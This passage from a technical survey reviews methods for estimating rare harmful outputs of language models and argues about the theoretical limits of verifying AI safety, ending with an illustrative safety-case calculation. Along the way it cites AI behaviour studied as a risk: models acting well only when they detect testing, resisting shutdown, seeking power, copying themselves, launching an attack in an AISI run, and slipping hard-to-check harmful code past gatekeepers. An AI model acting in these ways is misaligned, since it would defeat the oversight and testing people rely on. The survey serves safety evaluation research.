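Most of the estimates use importance sampling, which tests a system mainly on cases likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate for that selection. Suppose a coding agent fails only on requests that mention old folders. If one request in 10,000 mentions them and the agent fails on half of those, its failure rate is 0.00005. A tester who drew 100 requests at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure.

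Instead, she arranges for half of her test requests to mention old folders:

1. She gives each of these requests a weight equal to its normal probability divided by its probability in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. This is the density ratio.
2. She runs 100 tests. About 50 mention old folders, and the agent fails on, say, 24 of them.
3. She adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the number of tests, which gives 24 × 0.0002/100 = 0.000048.

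This estimate is within 4% of the true rate. The method is also unbiased, meaning the average of many estimates would equal the true rate.

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in a single experiment. Suppose the agent also always fails on requests in a certain file format, which make up one in 1,000, and the tester doesn't know this. The true rate is then 0.00105. Her test set contains these requests half as often as normal, so about 95% of the time she would see none and get an estimate around 21 times too low. If she saw one, that failure would have a weight of about 2 and push the estimate to about 0.02, which is far too high. Importance sampling works well only if the tester's choice of cases covers the main ways the agent fails.

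### Searching for inputs that cause a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set out the problem of estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution. They focus on properties too rare to find by random sampling.

Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They generated eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal strings and lists of English words, by drawing each token independently. The models always output their most likely next token, so only the input was random. A model "failed" if it output a particular target token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited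 each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, so random sampling would usually miss the target entirely.

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. One of their importance sampling methods calculates how much each input token tends to raise the target's logit. It draws new inputs in which the tokens that raise the logit are more common, then recalculates and repeats. Finally, it weights the successes as in the coding example. The method treats each input position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match.

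Their other method can find such combinations by taking a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it proposes changing one token, with a preference for changes that should raise the target's logit, and it accepts or rejects the change by a rule known as Metropolis–Hastings. The rule ensures that, in the long run, the walk visits each input with probability proportional to

P(x)e^(M(x)/T)

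where M(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the walk favours high logits. This is the same formula as for the best policy under a KL penalty, with inputs in place of actions.

### Extrapolating from internal activity

Both search methods fail if they can't find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers.

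They therefore tried to estimate probabilities without finding any successful inputs. Their main method of this kind has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 random inputs and record its last internal state before it calculates the logits. Each state is a list of 512 numbers.
2. Rescale the states so that their components are uncorrelated.
3. Find the smallest change from the average state that would make the model output the target. Split every recorded state into a part along that direction and a remainder.
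4. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and count the share that would produce the target.

For example, suppose the target appears only when the part and the remainder are both unusually large, and each is that large one time in 10,000. If they are independent, the target's probability is one in 100 million. About 6.5 recorded states would have a large part and about 6.5 would have a large remainder. Pairing them gives about 43 successful combinations, or one in 100 million of all combinations, which matches the target's probability.

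The estimate assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, which the rescaling doesn't guarantee. If large parts and large remainders never occurred together, the true probability would be zero, and if they always did, it would be one in 10,000. With many more samples, the method improved only up to a point and still did worse than the search methods, so Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption limits its accuracy. They also tried fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

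The loss used to score every method depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and a perfect estimate scores zero. The table gives averages over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, positions treated separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
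| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A method would get a loss of 1.48 by underestimating every probability about fourfold or overestimating every one about elevenfold. This accuracy is useful for events this rare. But only the random walk did as well on the largest model as on the smallest, and its loss on the largest ranged from 0.55 to 2.30 depending on the kind of input.

The target event was also trivial to recognise. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out. They suggest defining more realistic failures by a model's answer to a fixed question, such as whether some code contains bugs, but they didn't test this.

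Their longer-term interest is in models that behave well only when they detect a test. Testers could construct an input distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, however small, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. This would avoid the infinite density ratio that makes ordinary testing fail. Importance sampling would still have to find the trigger, so the proposal depends on better methods for extrapolating from internal activity.

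Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, where developers find inputs that cause failures and train on them. Extrapolating from internal states would give a new training method, but it would optimise a proxy. Training could lower the estimate by making the internal states violate the independence assumption, without reducing the actual failure rate.

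### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried a different method, adaptive multilevel splitting, on the same tiny models and targets. It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. It starts with a population of internal states drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones, and measures how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit in each. It discards the states whose shortfall exceeds a cut-off, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping them within the cut-off. It then tightens the cut-off and repeats until the remaining states produce the target.

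The estimate is the product of the survival rates. If half the states survived each round and the program needed 30 rounds, the estimate would be 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion, even though each round would only measure an event with a probability of one half.

Parulekar and Liu also object to how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. The original loss is undefined when an estimate is zero, which is common for the search methods. To deal with this, Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of the other targets. A developer with a real model would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's replacement loss is finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

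The best method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. When the two were penalised about equally, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, recombination beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might prefer a method with that tendency, but it is only a pattern observed on these models, so recombination's estimates cannot be treated as upper bounds for other models.

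The comparison is less reliable for the rarest targets. A target with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say the estimates don't certify safety. One reason is that splitting may find internal states that no actual text would produce.

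### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to models in actual use, with 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. For a fixed request x, they estimated f(x), the chance of a harmful reply. They sampled replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They made this version by comparing the model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then shifting its activity towards the unsafe average as it generated text.

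Each harmful reply gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version that produced it. If the original would write a reply once in a million attempts and the unsafe version once in 1,000, the reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The unsafe version has to stay close to the original model, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over a long reply. If the unsafe version is 5% more likely than the original to produce each token of a 200-token reply, it is about 17,000 times more likely to produce the whole reply. A few replies with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by having the unsafe version write only the opening and the original model write the rest. They can also blend the two models' token probabilities. A program picks the settings using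 a tenth of the requests.

With 1,000 samples, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and across the tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing any failures. It could also estimate how often harmless but leading questions produced flattery or invented facts, and was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

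Much smaller estimates are harder to trust. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply at five in a trillion. Ten thousand ordinary samples can't confirm that, and the comparison left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful reply. If the original model could produce a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version rarely produced, the estimate would be too low, as in the file format example.

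Low estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. Phi-4's estimated chance of helping with a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but harmful replies did appear sooner when Angell and colleagues sampled ordinary replies to the worst rewordings. A tiny f(x) for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that f(x) is tiny for other wordings of the same request.

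The failures in this work are more realistic than those defined by a single token, since a judge has to read the whole reply to recognise them. This makes the estimates more relevant but also less certain, because they don't count harmful replies that the judge misses.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined both sources of chance in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated f(x) for up to 1,000 prompts and used the ten highest values to predict the highest value among as many as 90,000 prompts.

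The prediction relies on a regular pattern in how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. This pattern follows from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, if the distribution of probabilities has a suitable tail.

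In the main test, an AI model generated 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's probability had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

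To save computation, the main test measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance. A model could give the same information in many other words, so this proxy can greatly understate the risk. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues' method needs less computation to get f(x) for whole replies, and they used it for similar forecasts. However, they split their rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could be in both the set used to make the forecasts and the set used to check them.

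Jones and colleagues also forecast harmful choices that no user had asked for. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which a model could seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself, and generated 100,000 system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities. For individual questions, their forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was modest in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no prompt in the small sample had raised that probability above one half. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

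All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, in larger numbers. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption. The method is better suited to predicting what happens when a product gets 100 times as many ordinary users.

### Certificates for a single prompt

BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates exact limits, rather than estimates, for a model's replies to one prompt. BEAVER always extends the most likely unfinished reply, and they prove that this lets it resolve everything above a given probability with as few runs of the model as any program of this type.

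The BEAVER evaluation covered five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the privacy task, a reply failed if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection. In the code task, it failed if the code matched a rule for insecure patterns, and in the toxicity task, it failed if a trained classifier labelled it toxic. Replies were limited to 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. A prompt counted as risky if the total probability of passing replies was below 90%, and as safe otherwise. The table shows what BEAVER could prove about 300 prompts per task. Most of the prompts without a proof had too much unexplored probability to be classified.

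| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a program that sampled whole replies, while running the model less than a quarter as many times. Checking one prompt took about two minutes.

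These are strong results about common failures, but "safe" here allows a bad reply up to 10% of the time, which is a very loose standard for any product with many users. Certifying a failure rate below one in a million would require resolving 99.9999% of the probability, but for Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 22 percentage points.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) searched for much rarer failures. Their program also explores possible replies token by token, but favours those that produce internal activity in the model similar to that of harmful replies. Whenever it finds a harmful reply, it adds that reply's exact probability to a running total. The search is guided by a heuristic, but the total is still a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, because missing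 harmful replies can only make the total too small.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens per experiment, they tested individual prompts on Phi-4 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Their lower bounds on the chance of a harmful reply ranged from zero to about one in a million. Several were extremely small, with the lowest nonzero one around 10⁻³⁴. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies, so it gave a lower bound of zero and upper bounds, with 95% confidence, of about 4% to 28%. In one typical case, the chance of a harmful reply lay between four in ten million and 5%. Those limits differ by a factor of about 120,000, so a developer could not have used them to determine whether the rate was above one in 10,000.

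Three of the four published experiments counted a reply as harmful if it contained any word from a list of three. This rule counts refusals that mention a listed word, and some of the replies it flagged were hedged or general remarks. The bound is exact for this rule, which is only a rough guide to harm.

### From one prompt to many

The 300 prompts for each task were randomly sampled from a distribution of requests wrapped in adversarial instructions, so a standard confidence interval gives a lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. For Llama-3.3-70B on code, 155 of the 300 prompts were proved risky, which means that at least 46% of the distribution is risky, with 95% confidence. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the true share could be higher.

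In their introduction, Wadhwa and colleagues apply the figure of at least 42% for every model to all three tasks, but their detailed results support it only for privacy, where a prompt counts as risky if it has more than a 10% chance of revealing a leaked address. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27% for every model. For toxicity, it ranges from at least 14% for Qwen3-4B to between 83% and 90% for the three worst models.

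These are all lower bounds on risk, and the same data give only a weak upper bound. Qwen3-4B had the best toxicity results, with 142 of 300 prompts proved safe, and the same kind of interval gives an upper bound of about 58% on the risky share of the distribution. No model's results came close to reassuring a buyer, but adversarial prompts are a severe test, and a certificate for ordinary requests might be much better.

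Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to test whether a model's answer can be reliably judged by reading its reasoning. They sampled chains of reasoning from two models and bounded the probability of a bad answer after each chain. When the reasoning contained draft code that passed the security rules, the final answer was still provably risky for 22% of chains from one model and 49% from the other. In the toxicity test, answers were rarely toxic after the model had decided to refuse. An auditor who reads reasoning to find sabotage would need to know which pattern applies.

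### Certifying the filter

The privacy and code rules are simple enough that a developer could check every reply against them and block those that fail. A certificate for the unfiltered model matters most when the model's weights are public, because an attacker can then remove any filter, as Wadhwa and colleagues note.

Where the developer controls access, it may be easier to certify a guardrail classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block a prompt or reply. A classifier normally gives the same result for the same text, so the only source of chance is which text it receives. If a model writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the classifier misses 1% of those, users see a harmful reply once in a million times. By the 3/n rule, showing that the classifier misses no more than 1% takes about 300 harmful replies with no misses. Establishing the final rate directly would take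 about three million ordinary tests with no failures.

Those 300 replies have to be typical of the harmful replies the model would produce in use. An unsafe version of the model could supply examples easily, but they would have to be weighted, as in Angell and colleagues' work, to represent the original model. The developer also needs a trustworthy bound on how often the original model is harmful. Someone has to judge which replies are harmful without relying on the classifier, or the test will miss whatever the classifier misses.

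### Long tasks

No experiment described here involved an agent working through a long task. Replies were at most 32 tokens long in the BEAVER tests and at most 128 in the tests by Nazeri and colleagues. If a model had on average 1.2 equally likely choices per token, it would have about 340 possible replies of 32 tokens, which a program could list, and about 14 billion of 128 tokens. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, and its results also depend on websites, other programs and people whose responses have no known probabilities.

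Importance sampling has the same difficulty. If the safe and unsafe versions of the model differ by 0.1% in the probability they give each token, the difference can compound to a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which requires a simulated user, but their experiments cover only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

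Serious failures by agents are also hard to detect with a rule. In the most serious AISI run, each of the agent's messages to the software project might have passed a keyword filter, and a judge would have had to follow the whole sequence to see what was wrong.

Splitting could be more promising for such tasks, because an agent often has to pass through a recognisable stage before it does serious harm. From the point where Anthropic restarted that AISI run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. If one run in 1,000 reached a similar point, attacks by that route would occur in about 0.08% of runs. A developer could measure each of these two rates with far fewer tests than observing the attack from the start would require. The resulting estimate would still cover only that route, and someone would have to decide which points in other tasks were similar enough to count.

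## Whether verification is possible in general

Existing certificates for particular language models are weak, and better tools might strengthen them. But several recent papers argue that no tool could certify AI systems in general, and they base this on undecidability and intractability. A problem is undecidable if no procedure answers it correctly in every case, however long it runs. A problem is intractable if such a procedure exists but takes too long on some cases to be usable.

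### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem of 1953 is the main result on undecidability. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. It uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Applied to the property "never deletes a user's files", the proof goes like this:

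1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write a new program that simulates M on w without touching anything else. If the simulation finishes, the new program deletes the user's files.
3. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops on w.

A checker that classified every program correctly could therefore be used to determine which programs stop, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. For other behavioural properties, the second step uses any program whose correct verdict differs from the verdict for a program that runs forever and does nothing.

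In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have yet to settle. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test that people could run in practice.

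Many programs are still easy to check. For example, a program that prints 0 and stops will never delete a file. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has.

### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

Pérez-Acle applies these ideas to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each program's code and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. He assumes that the programs can carry out any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and that the rules concern only visible behaviour.

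| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

A finite record can show that a program has performed a forbidden action, but not that it never will. If the program must eventually answer every request, an unanswered request in the record doesn't prove a violation, because the answer may come later.

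Adding rules still leaves some safe programs uncertified. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own certificate of safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would be unsafe, which contradicts the assumption. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

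A time limit makes every rule in the table checkable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But some programs can run the gatekeeper's check on themselves and then do the opposite of the verdict. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs. On real computers, too, a check that is guaranteed to finish may still be far too slow, because a program with only 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ states.

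Pérez-Acle's theorems concern the worst case, and he doesn't claim that deployed agents fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problem was rare except in programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper.

### Finite systems with too many inputs

A language model that takes at most 1,000 tokens has a finite number of possible inputs. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶.

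A verifier can do better by reading the network's weights and ruling out many inputs at once. In a ReLU network, a unit is active if its input is positive. Active units output their input unchanged, and inactive units output zero. Once we know which units are active, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to check. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive.

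Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network violates even a simple property is NP-complete. Anyone given an input that causes a violation can confirm it quickly, but no known method finds such inputs quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The complementary problem, showing that a network has no violations, is coNP-complete.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking every input remains coNP-complete even for networks only four units wide. The paper also considers feeding a network's output back in as its next input, as happens when a language model writes a long reply. Even estimating the worst output over many rounds is then NP-hard or worse, and it is undecidable if the number of rounds is unlimited. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that verifying simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete.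 The class EXPSPACE provably contains problems that no polynomial-time method can solve.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

A verifier is sound if it never passes an unsafe system and complete if it never rejects a safe one. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no verifier covering all possible inputs can be sound, complete and tractable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system. Giving up one of the three makes the task possible:

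- An exact solver is sound and complete, but can take exponential time.
- A fast method that calculates bounds on a network's output is sound, but rejects some safe networks.
- A score from a proxy is fast and applies to any system, but can pass unsafe ones.

A sound verifier can reject a safe network. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1, copies it into two hidden values a and b, and outputs a − b + 1, which is always 1. Interval bound propagation, a common fast method, tracks only the range of each value. It records that a and b are both between 0 and 1, but not that they are equal, so it calculates an output range of 0 to 2 and can't confirm that the output is at least 0.5.

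If we split the range of x in half and check each half separately, a and b can differ by at most 0.5. The lower bound rises to 0.5 and the network passes. Completeness required a second run here, and halving every range for a network with 100 inputs would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

Agarwal's argument combines the hardness of checking networks exactly with the assumption that a fast verifier can learn about a system only by testing a finite number of inputs. Agarwal derives this assumption from the time limit, but it doesn't follow, because interval bound propagation runs quickly and uses the network's weights to cover infinitely many inputs at once.

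The paper's experiment doesn't show that verification is impossible either. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bound propagation certified regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. An exact solver could easily check the whole square, because 32 units divide a plane into at most 529 linear pieces. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may not have been at least 0.5 across the whole square.

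### Claims that go beyond the proofs

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes further and calls perfectly safe machine learning logically impossible. The paper is an unrefereed preprint, as are several of the others discussed here. It assumes that a system can represent any yes-or-no function on a set of m inputs, that a safe system causes no harm on any input, and that society tolerates less risk as systems become more capable. Yao then turns a logical formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment of its variables. Checking whether a formula is true under every assignment is coNP-complete, so checking whether the system is safe is too.

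That is a reasonable worst-case result, but Yao also claims that it rules out verifying a failure rate of one in a billion. The theorem covers a non-zero tolerance only if that tolerance is below the smallest non-zero failure rate the system could have. A system with 1,000-bit inputs might fail on only one input, a rate of about 10⁻³⁰¹ if all inputs are equally likely. One in a billion is far higher, so the theorem doesn't apply. Developers could still support a claim that the system meets that tolerance statistically, if it passed all of the three billion tests that the 3/n rule requires.

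Yao's claim that safe systems have "measure zero", or make up a vanishing share of all possible systems, is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own data. In its test, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

Gumbau Mezquita extends Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. He assumes a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, where the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour. The rule must make at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that does nothing must be unsafe and remain unsafe after modification. Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status.

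He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certified safety. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which rules out a procedure that works for all programs but not a proof about a particular program. Suppose version 1 of a program outputs the number 1, and each version rewrites itself to output the next number. Its behaviour changes every time, yet we can easily prove that it will never output a negative number.

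Gumbau Mezquita also proves that some changing system can pass every check while remaining unsafe throughout. He assumes that the verifier sees only the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. The assumption covers ordinary testing but excludes verifiers that read code, which could certify the number-printing program without running it.

### Whether the worst case matters

A worst-case theorem shows that a given verifier fails on some systems, but not which ones. Großmann makes the same point about the hardness results but argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee.

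Yao gives a stronger reason to take the worst case seriously. A capable system with the wrong goal would search for the unusual situations in which its safeguards fail, so its failures wouldn't be random. People can also build hard cases deliberately. One of Yao's theorems concerns a system whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so finding that behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography.

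This is most worrying when a gatekeeper has to approve whatever code an AI system writes, because the system could make harmful code difficult to check. But the gatekeeper can refuse any program it can't verify. Pérez-Acle shows that it needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program. A warehouse might need its gatekeeper to admit 200 standard routines, which it could recognise by comparing the code. The gatekeeper would then refuse many harmless new programs, which may be acceptable depending on how much the owners wanted them.

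Trained networks fall somewhere between random programs and deliberately constructed traps. None of these theorems establishes how hard a typical one is to verify.

### Building systems that people can check

Developers can also choose designs that avoid the hardest cases. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024 preprint) proves that no program can judge the alignment of every possible AI model. Melo and colleagues, who published the paper in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, propose building AI systems that are guaranteed to halt.

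Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only moves the difficulty. A procedure can always decide whether one fixed, finite system meets a specification, but a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary specification holds in every possible finite system. The objection matters if a system may turn itself into any other finite system, but it matters much less to a company that wants to certify the one system it has built and will check each new version before running it.

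The amount of computation needed is a more serious problem for the proposal. A language model with a limit on its reply length always halts, but checking it exhaustively would still require testing at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Developers therefore need designs that always halt and also make the relevant property easy to check.

One option is to enforce a safety property outside the model. A sandbox that blocks a coding agent from writing outside the project folder protects all other files from changes whatever the agent tries to do, so developers can verify the sandbox instead of the agent. This works for forbidden actions that a program can recognise and stop in time. It is much harder to enforce a rule against giving subtly bad advice.

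Another way is to choose a narrower target. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers. The first proves that aligning a system to "all human values" is intractable. The second shows that corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, avoids the main barrier. The second paper also gives guarantees over one or many steps, and limits the chance of failure when the system learns or plans imperfectly.

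Großmann discusses a broader proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce quantitative guarantees. He objects that the guarantees hold only if the world model is accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in open and changing environments.

### What survives for goals and for failure rates

How strongly the impossibility results apply to goals depends on what a goal is. If a goal is a pattern of choices across all possible situations, it is a behavioural property, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program. Santos-Grueiro's theorem separately limits what finite tests can reveal about a single system.

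A goal could instead be part of a system's internal structure, like the scoring code in the robot arm. Rice's theorem doesn't cover structural properties, and some are easy to check by inspection. But nobody knows which structure to look for in a trained network. This is a gap in scientific knowledge, and none of these proofs shows that it is permanent.

In the first version of the paper, Agarwal tried to derive a stronger result about goals, arguing that two networks could behave identically on every input and still differ in how well aligned they are, because they might generalise differently to new inputs. But networks that agree on every possible input also agree on new ones. Agarwal cites the CoinRun experiments, but there pursuing the coin and running right coincided only on the training levels.

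The hardness results apply to guarantees about every input. A developer who wants such a guarantee has to restrict the inputs, simplify the system or accept a verifier that rejects many safe systems. An average failure rate over a known distribution is much easier to bound, because the 3/n rule depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible inputs. The hardness results do not affect this bound, which still depends on the judge and the density ratio.

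## Combining the three in one safety argument

Multiplying the figures from a limit on optimisation and a test record gives a bound on the risk of harm in use. The calculation below does this for an imaginary company that builds a quantilizer on top of a model that imitates its staff. The figures are invented for illustration, and the result does not come from any of the works discussed.

### Multiplying the bounds

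1. The company runs the base policy on a million independent test inputs, and a judge finds no harmful actions. By the 3/n rule, the base policy does harm on at most p = 3 in a million of these inputs, with 95% confidence.
2. A quantilizer makes each action at most 1/q times as likely, so it does harm at a rate of at most p/q. With q = 0.1, that is 3 in 100,000.
3. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, the rate in use is at most wp/q. With w = 5, that is 15 in 100,000.
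4. The chance of any harm in N uses is at most N times the rate for one use, whether or not the failures are independent.

With N = 1,000, this gives

chance of any harm ≤ Nwp/q = 1,000 × 5 × 0.000003/0.1 = 15%

A million clean tests therefore support only a weak claim about a thousand uses. The company would need about 15 million clean tests to lower the bound to 1%. With the original million, it could lower the bound to 1.5% by giving up selection and just imitating its staff (q = 1). The true risk could be far below 15%, because it reaches that level only if the base policy fails at the highest rate consistent with the tests, its harmful actions all score in the top tenth, and the failures occur on inputs that have become five times as common.

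The company could also get 1.5% with selection, by running the million tests on the finished quantilizer, but that result would apply only to the proxy it tested. A certificate for the base policy covers every proxy the company might later use, including a badly wrong one.

Some of the terms have much better support than others.

| Term | How the company gets it | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
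| p | Counts failures in tests of the base policy | The tests are independent and the judge misses nothing |
| q | Sets it in the selection code | The code really samples from the top slice |
| w | Groups inputs by type and compares their frequencies | Every type of input in use also appeared in testing, and each type fails at the same rate in both |
| N | Counts uses, or sets a limit on them | Each use starts afresh |

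If the judge misses a fifth of failures, the bound rises from 15% to about 19%. An error in w could be much larger, because the test record doesn't show which types of input it lacks.

### Harm that no single action causes

The tests count individual harmful actions, so the bound doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a shared folder and, during a later task, makes that folder public. A judge who reads one action at a time might consider both harmless. The company could then measure a p close to zero even if its agent often leaked records.

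One remedy is to treat a whole task as a single action. The company would then have to test the base policy on whole tasks and quantilize once over complete plans, because quantilizing each step compounds the 1/q multiplier. Testing whole tasks still misses combinations of actions across tasks, as when AISI's agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Sequences of actions also undermine the assumption that w = 5. An agent's early actions affect the inputs it receives later, so after three quantilized steps it could face some situation 1,000 times as often as the base policy would. The assumption is credible only if each use starts in a state that the agent's earlier actions couldn't have changed.

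### What evidence about the goal adds

If a type of input never appeared in testing, w has no limit and neither does the bound. Suppose one use in 1,000 involves such an input. The company can still bound the risk from the other 999, but without further evidence it has to assume that the unfamiliar one will go wrong.

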